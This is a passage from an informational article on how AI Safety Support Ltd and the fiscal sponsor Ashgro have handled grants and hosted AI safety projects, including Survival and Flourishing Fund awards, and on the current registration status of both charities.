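After the Holtman recommendation in the first half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund did not name AI Safety Support Ltd for any grant in the second half of the year. It named Ashgro as the receiving charity for two projects, Orthogonal ($713,000 in total), which works on the theory of AI alignment, and Timaeus ($455,400), which studies how neural networks develop during training. No record shows that AISS had hosted either group before.

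Part of AISS itself moved to Ashgro. Ashgro's 2023 tax return lists "AISS" as a programme that gave AI safety researchers subsidised treatment from a health professional who understood their work. Participants considered the programme a success, but Ashgro did not renew it because the money had run out.

The donation platform Every.org also lists AI Safety Support (AISS) as a project hosted at Ashgro. A fundraiser on the project's page for the Virtual AI Safety Unconference, an online event for new and established researchers, raised $2,345 from 26 supporters towards a goal of $10,000. AISS had started out under Rethink Charity's sponsorship, so this was its second time as a sponsored project.

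There is no evidence that other projects hosted by AISS moved to Ashgro. MATS moved from BERI's sponsorship to its own US charity. Ashgro paid BERI $10,320 in 2024 to support people who had finished MATS, but this does not suggest that Ashgro hosted the programme.

AI Safety Camp, a research programme that Linsefors and Hepburn helped organise before AISS, also uses Ashgro. Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Safety Camp* lists Ashgro as the receiving charity for a $200,000 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, including $110,000 in matching funds. It is not known whether AISS ever held money for the camp.

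### The present status of the two charities

Ashgro appears to be active. The US tax authority received its 2024 return in January 2026, and Holdings lists its tax-exempt status as active, with no history of revocation. In a hiring notice on the web forum LessWrong, Ashgro says it sponsors many AI safety projects and points readers to examples in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations.

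In January 2025, Cause IQ listed Ashgro's California charity registration as delinquent, which meant that Ashgro could not operate or raise money for charitable purposes there. Late paperwork often causes this, and Ashgro may have fixed the problem since. Charity Navigator lists a Sangro Inc with the same tax number and mission statement as Ashgro, so Ashgro may have changed its name, or the listing may be a mistake.

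AI Safety Support Ltd's position is less clear. CivicGraph still listed it as a registered charity in June 2026 but had no accounts for it after 2023, which could be a gap in the database. If Open Philanthropy's two MATS awards to AISS in 2024 went ahead, the charity received about US$3.1 million from them. The second, in October 2024, is the latest grant to AISS listed in Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support* (2026). There is no record that the charity has closed, but it is uncertain whether it has taken on any new projects since that grant.
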